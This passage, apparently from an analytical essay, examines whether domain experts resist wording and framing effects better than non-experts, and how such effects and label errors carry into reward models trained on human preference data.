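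Accounting knowledge could not have identified the better option in either problem, because both options had the same expected value. Reyna and colleagues also used a pair of problems in which the expected values differed. In the first, participants chose between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10 percent chance of $5 million, an 89 percent chance of $1 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. In the second, they chose between an 11 percent chance of $1 million and a 10 percent chance of $5 million. The second problem is the first with an 89 percent chance of $1 million removed from both options, so in both problems the riskier option is worth $390,000 more on average.

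Someone who follows the standard theory of rational choice should pick the riskier option in both problems or in neither. Instead, the share who picked it rose from 55 to 85 percent among accountants and from 54 to 90 percent among students, a pattern known as the Allais paradox. The accountants' smaller shift could easily be due to chance (p = 0.179). The accountants did give some weight to the numbers, since they took the risk more often in the first of these problems than in the disease and business problems about gains, where the gamble was worth no more than the sure option. An expert annotator may likewise give weight to a real difference in quality between two responses and still be influenced by how the choice is presented.

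Participants also took the cognitive reflection test, three puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but the answer is 5 cents. If framing effects came from a failure to check first impressions, people with higher scores should show smaller ones. This table gives the framing effect, in percentage points, at each score:

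| Puzzles solved | Students | Accountants |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 33 |
| 1 | 38 | 30 |
| 2 | 36 | 56 |
| 3 | 44 | 25 |

The effect was statistically significant at every score in both groups. Among students, it was larger at higher scores, the opposite of what we would expect if a failure to check caused it. The accountants showed no steady pattern. Those with perfect scores shifted by 25 points, compared with 44 for students with perfect scores, but this is weak evidence that expertise protects, because the comparison includes only about 80 accountants and the 60 or so who solved two puzzles shifted by 56 points.

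The accountants and students had almost identical scores on the test, which makes it easier to separate the effect of professional training from that of a general tendency to reflect. But both groups scored well above the average of 35 earlier samples. The students were therefore unusually able non-experts, so the study can't show whether accountants are steadier than the general public.

In some tasks, skill with numbers even makes people less consistent. People rate a small chance of winning $9 as more attractive when the alternative outcome is losing 5 cents than when it is losing nothing, apparently because $9 looks large beside 5 cents. In a study of accountants, actuaries and a diverse lay sample, Peters, Fennema and Tiede found that people with better number skills were more likely to rate the inferior bet as better, probably because they make more comparisons between the numbers,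 including ones that should not affect the answer.

### Intelligence agents, physicians and judges

The best-known evidence that experts can be more susceptible to framing than novices comes from intelligence agents. In *Developmental Reversals in Risky Decision Making* (2014), Reyna, Christina Chick and colleagues gave agents, college students and older college-educated adults 30 risky choices, worded as gains and as losses. The agents showed larger framing effects than the students and were more confident in their decisions. The older adults were generally as susceptible as the students, sometimes more so, but less so than the agents.

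The sample was small, with 36 intelligence officers, 63 students and 54 other adults (Jarrett, 2013, *Intelligence agents more prone to irrational decision making than students*). About three-quarters of the officers were special agents and 16 percent worked in administration, so they were mostly a different group from the intelligence analysts on Shanteau's list of poor performers. The scenarios involved saving human lives, as in the disease problem, so they tested experience with risk in general more than knowledge of intelligence work.

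The researchers also ran a manipulation based on fuzzy-trace theory, which made the students as biased as the agents. This supports the idea that the groups differed in how they represented the problems, not in ability. But 36 agents are too few to show that professional experience usually enlarges framing effects, especially since the much larger group of accountants showed no such increase. The number of problems might also have contributed to the difference, because someone who answers many similar problems in both wordings can notice the pattern and correct for it, and students may be more alert to that kind of test than agents.

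Physicians have been tested on problems closer to their own work. Helm and colleagues describe a 1991 experiment in which Christensen and colleagues gave medical students, residents and physicians twelve clinical scenarios. Each required a choice between surgery and medical treatment, and described the outcomes either as survival and success or as death and failure. The medical students showed no significant framing effect in any scenario, but the residents and physicians chose medical treatment more often when they read about survival or success.

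Helm and colleagues take this as evidence that expertise increases the framing effect. The result is suggestive, but as with Horvath and Wiegmann's scenarios, a significant effect in one group and none in another doesn't show that the groups differ. Medical students are also partly trained, so the experiment compares levels of medical training rather than doctors with laypeople. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that clinical experience removes the effect, because physicians make decisions of this kind at work.

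Judges' expertise is also uneven. Helm and colleagues cite research in which judges, but not jurors, could distinguish between different types of harm in a legal case. Reyna and colleagues point out that judges still show framing effects and don't necessarily have strong number skills. A judge's training can therefore improve their legal distinctions without making their choices between a certain loss and a gamble less sensitive to framing. However, judges are a weaker test of the theory than accountants because their framing effects might come from difficulty with the numbers.

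### Professionals deciding for someone else

Annotators choose on behalf of users, and people deciding for others might think less emotionally about gains and losses. *(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing* (Mayiwar, 2025) tested this in four preregistered experiments with 1,337 people in Norway. The participants were 271 financial advisers at a trade union, 237 people (mostly leaders) in local government, 239 people at a hospital, and 590 employees and leaders from various organisations.

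Mayiwar adapted the disease problem to the participants' work. The financial advisers chose between pension investments, the local government and hospital groups considered layoffs, and the mixed group faced a salary negotiation. Some participants decided for themselves and others for a client or colleague. Each participant saw the problem worded once as gains and once as losses, in random order, and rated their preference from 1 (safe option) to 9 (risky option).

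In all four experiments, people leaned further toward the risky option when they read about losses, but only by 0.3 to 0.4 points, while individual ratings typically varied by about 2. The effects were statistically significant, but the evidence for each was modest because Mayiwar's Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect and no effect, were inconclusive. Deciding for someone else did not reliably change the framing effect, though Mayiwar acknowledges that the samples were too small to detect a partial reduction.

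The small shifts can't be credited to these professionals' experience, because Mayiwar's experiments had no group of non-experts facing the same workplace problems. The professionals also saw both versions of one problem in quick succession, so many could have noticed that the options were the same and kept their answers consistent. In the accountants' study, the two wordings appeared in unrelated problems, which hid the connection. Annotation is similar in this respect, because an annotator normally sees a pair under one set of instructions and has no second version to compare it with.

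### The profession closest to annotation

An annotator's task, considered alone, seems most like a grain inspector's or a livestock judge's. All three apply shared standards to item after item, and the items don't change while being judged. Shanteau thought that unchanging material made skill easier to acquire. Annotators also get far more practice through repetition than Reyna and colleagues' accountants got from two problems.

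The resemblance is weaker for feedback. Larrick and Feiler argue in *Expertise in Decision Making* that experts need immediate and accurate feedback about relationships in the world. An annotator may hear that a reviewer rejected a label or that colleagues disagreed with it, but this is feedback about other people's opinions. The user who wrote the prompt doesn't report which response solved the problem. Annotators may therefore become very good at predicting what reviewers accept without learning which response was better.

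This kind of feedback could even preserve a framing effect. If a phrase in the guidelines leads most people to favour longer answers, a reviewer who reads it will tend to approve the labels it produces and question the others, so annotators will learn to favour longer answers more consistently. Like the physician on the typhoid ward, they would see their judgments repeatedly confirmed by a check with the same fault.

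Some annotation tasks offer better feedback. A programmer can run the code in both responses, and a mathematician can check a proof. For these tasks, experience should improve accuracy much as Kahneman and Klein describe, and an annotator who has just watched one program fail is unlikely to be influenced by the wording of the question. That advantage disappears if both programs work and the annotator has to say which is clearer.

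Assigning annotators to subjects they trained in has a similar limit. Chemists can find errors in chemistry answers that other people miss, but the accountants' results suggest that a familiar topic won't protect them when neither option is clearly better. If Helm and colleagues are right about the physicians, familiarity might even make annotators slightly more susceptible.

Auditors are probably the closest comparison. They check other people's documents against written standards, and their work mixes verifiable facts with matters of judgment. An annotator who confirms a date and then decides which answer is more helpful does the same on a smaller scale. About 41 percent of the accountants in Reyna and colleagues' study worked mainly in audit. For evenly matched responses, it is therefore sensible to start by assuming that wording will affect experts and able non-experts about equally.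 This is an inference from choices between a sure thing and a gamble, and it can't be used to estimate the size of the effect in annotation.

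## How an expertise gap is measured and how it reaches a reward model

Measuring a wording effect in percentage points can make experts look less affected by it than they are. Suppose a change of wording raises the share of annotators who prefer response A from 50 to 73 percent. In a group where 95 percent already prefer A, an equally strong effect would raise the share only to about 98 percent, because few people are left to persuade. Experts will often agree this much, since they can see errors that other people miss. Fewer of their labels would change, which is a benefit, but it would come from knowing the answer rather than from resisting the wording.

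Log-odds separate the two. If a share p of a group chooses an option, the log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 at 50 percent, 1 at 73 percent and 2.94 at 95 percent. A framing effect on this scale is the log-odds under one wording minus the log-odds under the other:

framing effect = ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₂ / (1 − p₂))

expertise gap = framing effect in non-experts − framing effect in experts

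A positive gap means that the wording sways experts less. This is how the calculation works for the disease and meltdown problems in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2015 study, where the percentages are the shares who gambled:

| Group | "Die" wording | "Saved" wording | Framing effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other academics | 83%, log-odds 1.59 | 43%, log-odds −0.28 | 1.87 |
| Philosophers | 79%, log-odds 1.32 | 32%, log-odds −0.75 | 2.08 |

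The gap is 1.87 − 2.08, or about −0.21, so the wording affected the philosophers slightly more. The same formula gives 1.46 − 1.59, or about −0.13, for the students and accountants whom Reyna, Roue and colleagues compared in 2025.

### What the 2015 study could detect

Schwitzgebel and Cushman didn't report the gap in this form. They fitted a logistic regression, which adds up the contributions of several factors to the log-odds:

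log-odds of gambling = b₀ + b₁F + b₂G + b₃FG

F is +1 for the "die" wording and −1 for the "saved" wording, and G is +1 for philosophers and −1 for other academics. Changing the wording from "saved" to "die" raises F by 2, so it changes the log-odds by 2b₁ + 2b₃ for philosophers and by 2b₁ − 2b₃ for the others. The gap between the groups, which is the others' effect minus the philosophers', is therefore −4b₃. Many regressions code such factors as 0 and 1, which would make the interaction coefficient b₃ itself the difference between the groups. A reader who assumed that coding here would underestimate the gap by a factor of four.

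The published interaction is an odds ratio of 1.1 (95 percent confidence interval 0.93 to 1.2). An odds ratio is the exponential of a coefficient, so the limits for the gap are −4 × ln(1.2) and −4 × ln(0.93), or about −0.73 and +0.29.

The raw figures support this conversion. With 475 philosophers and 903 other academics, split evenly between the wordings, the gap has a standard error of about 0.26 and an interval from −0.73 to +0.31. The central odds ratio estimate of 1.1 is less useful because rounding has distorted it. It converts to a gap of −0.38, but the percentages imply an odds ratio closer to 1.05.

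The interval runs from a framing effect about a sixth smaller in philosophers than in other academics to one about two-fifths larger. This is strong evidence against the idea that training in philosophy halves the effect, but a modest benefit is still possible.

Statistical power is the chance that a study detects a difference of a given size if the difference exists. Schwitzgebel and Cushman report 95 percent power for an interaction odds ratio of 0.81 or 1.23, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.83. That gap is very large, since the philosophers' framing effect would have to be 44 percent smaller than the other academics'. The reported power may be slightly optimistic, because an ordinary two-sided test with a standard error of 0.26 needs a gap of about 0.95 to reach 95 percent power. A study of this size would miss a true gap of 0.29 about four times in five.

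This is consistent with the interval because power is the chance, before the data are collected, of detecting a gap of a given size, whereas the interval shows which gaps are compatible with the data. Because the philosophers' effect was larger than the other academics', the results are stronger evidence against a moderate protective effect than the power figure alone suggests. But a study of annotators that had the same precision and found no significant gap could easily have missed a benefit worth paying for.

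### Transfer of direction and transfer of size

Slough and Tyson (2025), in *Sign-Congruence, External Validity, and Replication*, distinguish two ways a finding can hold in a new setting. It has exact external validity if an otherwise identical experiment would produce the same effect there, and sign-congruent external validity if the effect would at least have the same sign. The size of an effect carries over only if the finding has exact external validity, but sign-congruent validity is enough for its direction to carry over.

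It is reasonable to hope that the direction of a framing effect carries over. If loss wording makes philosophers gamble more, it may well make chemists gamble more too. The direction of the expertise gap is harder to predict, because the 2015 estimate is close to zero and the true gap could have either sign. If the gap among annotators were +0.10, its sign would differ from that of the 2015 estimate, but a developer would have nearly the same problem, since experts would still be about as easy to sway as anyone else. The finding that matters to the developer is the gap's small size.

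Slough and Tyson also show that studies must measure the same outcome in the same way, and compare the same conditions, for a comparison of their results to show whether a finding transfers. Otherwise, a difference in design can look like a failure to transfer. The disease problem is a good example. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* puts the typical effect at about 0.60 standard deviations, or roughly 1.1 in log-odds. *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic* reports 1.24 overall and 1.37 among American participants.

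The philosophers' effect of 2.08 is much larger than those figures, and subtracting it from 1.1 or 1.37 gives a gap between −1.0 and −0.7. Their training can't explain most of that gap, because the 2015 study's comparison group answered the same questions and had an effect of 1.87. The study also used different numbers and recruited people differently. A 1998 meta-analysis by Anton Kühberger, which Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite, found no significant difference in framing effects between types of participant.

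Random errors average out as studies accumulate, but Slough and Tyson show that differences in design can become a bigger problem. Going from vignettes to annotation changes the people, the wording, the judgment being made and the setting all at once. If an annotation study found a gap of +0.5, nobody could tell from that result alone which of these changes had produced it.

### How much framing effects vary within one task

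The disease problem's framing effect is dependable in direction but less so in size. The psychologist Michael DeKay and colleagues tested it with metastudies, which replace one large experiment with many tiny ones, each using a different combination of details. In three metastudies with 2,338 participants, reported in *Accelerating Psychological Science With Metastudies*, the effect held up across most of the details varied, but it was up to twice as large when a slightly risky option replaced the certain one. Prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of choices under risk, predicts a smaller effect in that case, and fuzzy-trace theory predicts no change. *Probabilities and the risky-choice framing effect* (2023) replicated another of the metastudies' results, that the effect is smaller when the gamble's probabilities are extreme, such as 1 or 99 percent.

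The way a problem describes its options can even reverse the effect. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, gave 1,697 American adults four choices each, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. Some read the standard descriptions, in which the certain option mentions only the people saved or only the people who die. Others read complete descriptions, such as "200 people are saved and 400 people are not saved", or descriptions that gave only one side of each option. The last column of this table converts the percentages to log-odds:

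| Description of the options | Gambled, gain wording | Gambled, loss wording | Framing effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.8% | 47.5% | 1.06 |
| Both sides of both options | 25.0% | 34.9% | 0.48 |
| Gains: good side of the certain option, bad side of the gamble. Losses: the reverse | 11.3% | 82.3% | 3.60 |
| Gains: bad side of the certain option, good side of the gamble. Losses: the reverse | 62.0% | 20.7% | −1.83 |

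With complete descriptions, nobody has a reason to read "200 saved" as "at least 200", yet some of the framing effect remained, so David Mandel's explanation can't account for all of it. But the effect was less than half its standard size, which suggests that one-sided descriptions produce much of the usual framing effect. Schwitzgebel and Cushman used the standard one-sided descriptions. If philosophers respond to complete descriptions as the public does, their framing effect would fall from 2.08 to around 1.

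DeKay didn't compare experts with non-experts, so these results don't show whether the expertise gap varies as much as the framing effect does. It would still be unwise to apply any number from the disease problem to annotation, because changing what the options mention moved the effect from −1.83 to 3.60 within the same task. That range is far wider than any expertise gap consistent with the philosophers' data.

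### How a new condition can change the gap

A deadline, a bonus or a rubric might make everyone easier or harder to sway without affecting the gap at all. It changes the gap only if it affects experts and non-experts differently. The table applies some invented changes to the 2015 figures:

| Change | Non-experts' framing effect | Experts' framing effect | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.87 | 2.08 | −0.21 |
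| Both effects fall by 1 | 0.87 | 1.08 | −0.21 |
| Both effects halve | 0.93 | 1.04 | −0.11 |
| Only the experts' effect falls by 1 | 1.87 | 1.08 | 0.79 |
| Only the non-experts' effect falls by 1 | 0.87 | 2.08 | −1.21 |

A condition can change both groups' effects by the same amount or by the same proportion. Subtracting the same amount from both effects leaves the gap unchanged, while halving both effects reduces the gap by half. Neither can turn a negative gap into a positive one. An experiment that tests only experts, or only crowdworkers, can show that a deadline enlarges framing effects in that group, but not how the deadline changes the gap.

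An annotation condition affects only experts or only novices when the other group can't use it. Extra time to check a chemical reaction helps someone who knows how to check it. A worked example in the guidelines might help a novice more, because the expert already knows what it teaches. The extra time would widen the gap between the groups and the example would narrow it, so it is hard to defend a general claim about whether annotation favours experts without looking at each condition separately.

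The new setting can also use a different kind of frame, and then the 2015 figures are no longer a sensible starting point. In *Are all Framing Effects Created Equal?*, Thibodeau and Flusberg gave people in the United States and India a risky choice problem and a metaphor task, which tests whether changing the metaphor used to describe an issue changes what people think of it. Performance on one task was unrelated to performance on the other in both countries. They infer that the two effects depend on different processes. This is reasonable but not secure, since short tasks measure an individual's susceptibility only roughly, and rough measurement can hide a real relationship. The result is still a reason to doubt that resistance to "saved" and "die" would predict resistance to "more helpful" and "less harmful".

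### From a framing effect to a score

In the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds that an annotator prefers response A to response B are r_A − r_B, the difference between the responses' reward scores. Suppose a developer collects labels on the same pair under two wordings and trains a reward model on each set. If both models fit their labels perfectly, r_A − r_B will differ between them by exactly the framing effect, measured in log-odds. The expertise gap is how much smaller this discrepancy would be if experts did the labelling instead of non-experts.

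Some effects of wording never get that far. If a phrase in the guidelines makes both responses seem better by the same amount c, the amount cancels:

(r_A + c) − (r_B + c) = r_A − r_B

Adding the same constant to every response's score doesn't change the preferences between them, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, shows that the constant can also vary from prompt to prompt, because annotators only compare responses to the same prompt. Suppose lenient guidelines raise an annotator's helpfulness ratings for two such responses from 3 and 1 to 4 and 2. A study of the ratings would find a framing effect of one point, but the annotator would still prefer the same response by the same margin. Experiments that ask people to rate one item at a time can therefore exaggerate how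 much a frame would affect a reward model trained on comparisons.

Comparing ratings of Push and Switch would cancel only part of the order effect in the trolley problems. People who saw Push first rated Push about 0.3 points worse than people who saw Switch first. They also rated Switch worse, by about 1 point if the figure for all respondents, including those who saw Drop, applies to them. The comparison would cancel the shared 0.3 points and leave a difference of about 0.7.

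A frame that adds c to only one response changes the difference by the full c. For example, asking which response is more thorough may favour the longer one. If annotators tend to favour whichever response they read first, the developer can randomise the order so that each response gets the advantage about half the time, which turns most of the effect into noise. Guidelines are harder to balance because every annotator normally reads the same ones. A developer could randomise the wording of the guidelines too, but would first have to think of another way to ask for the same judgment.

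The wording of guidelines can also change how much weight annotators give to each criterion. A statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun, also called *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a simple reward model in which a response's score is a weighted sum of its features, so the difference between two scores is the weighted sum of the differences in their features. Suppose response A is 1 point more correct than B but 2 points less clear. With a weight of 1 on correctness and 0.3 on clarity, the difference is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and 60 percent of annotators prefer A. If the guidelines emphasize readability and the weights become 0.8 and 0.6, the difference is 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4, and 40 percent prefer A.

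Reweighting has the largest effect when criteria conflict. If the two responses were equally clear, the same change of weights would lower support for A only from 73 to 69 percent. Reweighting also has wider effects than a mistake about one pair, because the reward model applies the learned weights to responses that no annotator has seen.

Reweighting makes it unclear what should count as a framing effect in experts. If a phrase stresses correctness, an expert who can see that A is more correct will respond strongly to it, while a non-expert who can't see this will barely respond. A developer may want experts to respond this way, but the formula would record a larger framing effect for them even though they had only followed the instructions. The expertise gap therefore measures protection against framing only when the two wordings ask for the same judgment.

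### Random mistakes and shared pushes

Annotators also make mistakes that have nothing to do with wording, such as clicking the wrong button. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, represent these as random flips: each label has the same probability e of coming out reversed. If P is the probability that an annotator would prefer A without flips, the probability of a label for A becomes:

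(1 − e)P + e(1 − P) = e + (1 − 2e)P

With P at 0.73 and one label in ten flipped, the probability that a label favors A is 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.73, or about 0.68. The fitted score difference shrinks from 1 to 0.78, but A still scores higher. As long as e is below one half, flips move every pair closer to an even split without changing which response is preferred.

A developer who knows the flip rate e can correct the observed share by subtracting e and dividing by 1 − 2e. Chowdhury and colleagues build a similar correction into direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains an AI system on preference labels without a separate reward model. Their correction also applies to reward models, but it reduces precision. Their bound on the error grows by a factor of 1 / (1 − 2e) and falls with the square root of the number of labels. To keep the same bound, a developer therefore needs about 1.6 times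 as many labels at a flip rate of 10 percent and about six times as many at 30 percent. Developers rarely know the rate, and Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing it by testing several values on held-out data.

Random flips can also create a false expertise gap. If non-experts' true choices matched the philosophers', at 79 and 32 percent, but they carelessly gave the opposite answer 5 percent of the time, their observed shares would be about 76 and 34 percent and their framing effect would be 1.83. Compared with philosophers who made no such mistakes, they would show a gap of −0.25, slightly larger than the one in the 2015 data. Carelessness alone can make non-experts look less affected by framing. The real comparison group gambled more under both wordings, which doesn't fit this pattern, but the problem could be serious in a study that compares careful specialists with hurried crowdworkers.

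Unlike random flips, a shared frame pushes annotators' labels in the same direction. If the guidelines add 0.5 to the log-odds of choosing the longer response, 62 percent of annotators will choose it in a pair that would otherwise split evenly, however many labels the developer collects. A correction for random flips will not recover the even split, because it assumes that mistakes are equally likely in both directions.

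In an example of a small shared shift from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, annotators produce a fifth of the labels under conditions that raise the probability of choosing one response by 15 percentage points. Across all labels, an even split becomes 53 to 47, and the fitted score difference moves by about 0.12. If annotators who work under the same conditions also tend to agree with one another, the labels carry less information than the same number of independent labels, which makes the shift harder to detect but doesn't reduce it. In another of their examples, 1,000 annotators in clusters of 200 provide only about as much information as 48 independent ones.

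Training the AI system can then amplify a shift in the reward model's scores. Developers usually penalise the system for drifting too far from its starting point, and the weaker this penalty, λ, the more strongly scores affect behaviour. If training reaches its theoretical optimum, a shift of Δ in the score difference between two responses multiplies the odds of producing one over the other by e^(Δ/λ), where e is now the base of natural logarithms. If λ is 0.1, a shift of 0.12 multiplies the odds by about 3.3. These values are illustrative, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk do not claim to have measured such a shift in real annotation.

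### Corrupting labels on purpose

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) measured how many wrong labels a reward model can tolerate. Wu took 160,800 labelled pairs from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, and reversed a random 10, 20, 30 or 50 percent of the labels. Wu then trained two kinds of reward model, DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (about 2 billion), on the original data and on each altered version. To reduce the effect of chance, Wu repeated the training five times for DeBERTa and three times for Gemma. Wu tested all the models on the same 8,552 pairs, which kept their original labels.

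The main measure was the reward margin, the average score of the preferred response minus the average score of the other. Wu fitted a curve to the margins and estimated that DeBERTa's margin fell by half when 16.3 percent of labels were wrong, and Gemma's when 32.6 percent were wrong.

The formula for random flips explains part of this. In a pair where 95 percent of annotators agree, a flip rate of 16.3 percent should reduce the score difference by about half, which fits DeBERTa's result. But a model that fitted the flipped labels perfectly would lose half of the score difference on any pair by a flip rate of 25 percent, and Gemma didn't lose half until 32.6 percent. The formula is therefore only a rough guide to real reward models. Two models are also too few to show that larger ones are generally more robust.

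Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the model scores the preferred response higher, was much less sensitive to corruption. At 10 percent corruption it fell by only 0.9 percentage points, and for DeBERTa it stayed above 61 percent up to 30 percent corruption. The formula predicts this, because flips shrink score differences without changing which response scores higher. The correlation between a response's length and its score also rose, from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 at 30 percent corruption.

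Which labels were wrong mattered as much as how many. Wu reversed the labels on either the 30 percent of pairs with the largest margins (the clear pairs) or the 30 percent with the smallest (the close pairs). Reversing the clear pairs left most of the signal intact, while reversing the close pairs nearly destroyed it in both kinds of model. With DeBERTa, reversing the close pairs changed which response the model ranked higher in 40 percent of test pairs, compared with 23 percent for the clear pairs. Reversing half of all labels at random, which leaves nothing to learn, changed the ranking in 44 percent.

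This is worrying for framing effects because they change labels mostly on close pairs. A framing effect of 0.5 in log-odds moves an even split by 12 percentage points, but it moves a pair on which 95 percent of annotators already agree by less than 2. An expert who can find a decisive error turns some close pairs into clear ones, which protects those labels even if the expertise gap is zero. On pairs that remain close for experts too, expertise would protect the labels only if the gap were positive.

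Wu also tested whether worse scores lead to worse choices. For each of 200 prompts, an AI model wrote 64 responses, a corrupted reward model picked the one it scored highest, and Wu judged the pick with a reward model trained on the original labels. The benefit of choosing this way shrank as corruption increased and vanished at 50 percent. But the corrupted models' own scores kept rising as they had more responses to choose from, so a developer watching only those scores would have seen steady improvement.

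The figures of 16.3 and 32.6 percent are not safe limits for a badly worded guideline. Wu reversed labels without regard to what the responses contained, apart from how close the pair was. A frame that changed only 5 percent of labels, always in favour of the longer response, would still teach the reward model to prefer length. Wu also tested on labels without the added errors, whereas a developer usually tests a reward model on labels that annotators produced under the same guidelines as the training labels. Those test labels reflect the same frame, so a model that has learned it will score better on the test, whether or not the annotators were experts.

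## Long responses judged side by side

Readers of the disease problem must assume that its figures are exact scientific estimates. An epidemiologist may know that nobody can forecast deaths so precisely, but still has to take the numbers as given. In most vignettes, the facts are fixed in this way so that people can disagree only about how to judge them, which makes subject knowledge almost useless. Annotators can't assume that the facts they read are correct. Either response may contain a wrong dose or an invented reference, which someone who knows the subject can find.

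Checkable claims could create a gap between experts and non-experts that no vignette study would have detected. Length could narrow that gap, because a reader who can't keep track of forty claims may rely on tone, layout and general impression instead, and a cardiologist has no special skill in judging those. Annotators also always have two answers to compare side by side, whereas most participants in framing experiments saw only one version of a problem.

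### Facts that an expert can check

Suppose a user writes that their father is 72 and about to have heart surgery, and asks how dangerous it is. Responses A and B are equally long, at several paragraphs each. A says that 90 out of 100 patients like him are alive five years later, and B says that 10 out of 100 die within five years. NVIDIA's guidelines would exclude this prompt, but a developer who hires doctors presumably wants labels on questions like it.

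If the two responses differ only in wording, a heart surgeon has nothing to correct, and medical training may not protect the surgeon from being swayed by the wording. McNeil, Pauker and Sox (1982) gave patients, graduate students and physicians figures on two cancer treatments, surgery and radiation. All three groups found surgery considerably more attractive relative to radiation when the figures gave the probability of living rather than dying.

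An annotator is choosing an answer, not a treatment, and the wording is part of the answer. Gigerenzer (2014) argues that doctors can use a frame to hint at a recommendation. A doctor can give the survival rate to suggest that an operation is a good idea, the mortality rate to suggest that it isn't, or both to stay neutral. If that is right, a surgeon who prefers the response with the survival rate because the patient clearly needs the operation has a good reason, and it would be a mistake to count that preference as a framing effect in an experiment. A loaded phrase in the annotation guidelines is different because it contains no information about either response.

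Suppose Response B now says that the father can keep taking warfarin, a blood thinner, until the morning of the operation. This is a mistake, because patients normally stop it about five days before major surgery. Suppose also that 80 percent of surgeons and 20 percent of laypeople notice the mistake and choose A however the guidelines are worded. The others would split evenly under neutral guidelines, but a phrase that favours B lowers their log-odds of choosing A by 0.5, so only 38 percent of them choose A.

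| Group | Choose A, neutral guidelines | Choose A, guidelines that favour B | Framing effect in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeons | 90% | 87.6% | 0.25 |
| Laypeople | 60% | 50.2% | 0.40 |

The expertise gap of +0.15 appears because people who notice the mistake stop responding to the wording. Real surgeons may not do that. Some would weigh the mistake against B's warmer tone, and a strong enough phrase could still sway them.

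Non-experts miss many factual mistakes. To test AI judges, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) had a model write pairs of long factual answers, then added errors by hand to one answer in each pair (*Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*). Three non-expert annotators called an average of 18 percent of the pairs a tie. When they chose an answer, they picked the one without the added errors 77 percent of the time.

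That leaves room for experts to do better, but Findeis and colleagues didn't test any. They found that a web-search tool raised one AI judge's score on the same pairs from 63 to 81 percent. Anyone with a search engine and enough patience could therefore probably gain part of an expert's advantage, and NVIDIA's annotators were allowed to search.

### Length and presentation

The warfarin sentence doesn't help annotators who skim past it. Findeis and colleagues point out that annotators can easily miss a single false statement among many and may then judge by writing style. They add that someone who doesn't understand a programming language may also judge code by its style. A programmer who knows the language can still miss a bad line in a long program. If length cut the share of surgeons who notice the warfarin mistake from 80 to 30 percent, and the share of laypeople from 20 to 10 percent,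 the gap in the example would fall from 0.15 to 0.08.

Evidence on presentation comes from Compar:IA, a French government website where members of the public put a question to two anonymous AI models and vote for the better answer. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) fitted a Bradley–Terry model to 127,092 of these votes. Their version bases the odds of winning on which AI model wrote each answer and how the answers differ in formatting, length and language. The last column of this table converts their results into the share of votes an answer would get in an otherwise even pair.

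| One standard deviation more of | Change in the odds of winning | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| Varied vocabulary | +16.8% | 53.9% |
| Bold text | +11.0% | 52.6% |
| Length | +8.3% | 52.0% |

Each difference is small, but together they matter for rankings. Adjusting for presentation moved 36 of the 116 AI models by ten places or more. Voters may not have been making a mistake, since an answer with more bold text may be better organised and a longer one may be more complete. Zilinskas and colleagues compared their rankings with outside tests of ability and found no sign that the adjusted ranking was the better measure.

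The association with bold text was much weaker when voters had exchanged several messages with the models. Those voters may have read more closely, but they also chose to continue the conversation, so they may have been different people with different questions.

Zilinskas and colleagues found no sign that an answer's position affected its chance of winning. The model labelled A won 49.94 percent of the votes. This doesn't rule out an influence from earlier pairs, which would be closer to what happened in the trolley experiments.

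Scientists show a somewhat different pattern. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed 12,249 comparisons that 102 researchers made between AI-written answers to scientific questions. Answers that drew on a wider variety of sources were slightly more likely to win, by 1.8 percentage points per standard deviation. Answers with more citations in total were less likely to win, by 3.5 points. Longer answers did worse by 1.2 points, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

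These results don't establish that experts are less swayed by length than the public, because the two groups judged different questions and answers from different AI models, and the two teams made different adjustments. Hou and colleagues adjusted for how much content each answer had that the other lacked, and an answer with more such content won more often, by 4.2 points. Much of what readers like about a longer answer may be that extra content, so the adjustment could have removed a preference for length that Zilinskas and colleagues' model would have kept.

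In a smaller dataset of 169 comparisons by PhD-level annotators, Hou and colleagues again found a preference for varied sources and fewer citations. The annotators also penalised answers whose citations didn't match the reference list, a fault that anyone can find by comparing the two.

Neither team compared experts with non-experts on the same pairs. Their results suggest that presentation is associated with small differences in preference among both the public and scientists, but they can't show which group responds to it more. The case for a smaller gap in long responses therefore rests mainly on the argument that experts miss things too.

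### Comparing two options at once

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students what they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger dictionary. Those who saw only one tended to offer more if it was the smaller, undamaged one, though that difference on its own was not statistically significant.

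Hsee's explanation is that some features are hard to judge without a comparison. Few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but everyone knows that a torn cover is a defect. When people see both dictionaries together, they can compare the number of entries, so they give it more weight.

Hsee then used this idea to predict a reversal between two candidates for a programming job. One had a grade average of 4.9 out of 5 and had written 10 programs in the required language. The other had an average of 3.0 and had written 70. Students at the same university knew what the grades meant but had little idea how much experience 10 or 70 programs was. As predicted, students who saw only one candidate offered a higher salary when the grades were better, while those who saw both tended to favor the one with more experience.

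*Choice Bracketing revisited* later replicated the first half of this result. People who each saw only one candidate favoured the one with better grades by 0.47 standard deviations. Among people who saw both, the difference shrank to 0.05 but didn't reverse. Viewing options together seems to shift weight toward features that are hard to judge alone, though not always enough to change which option people prefer.

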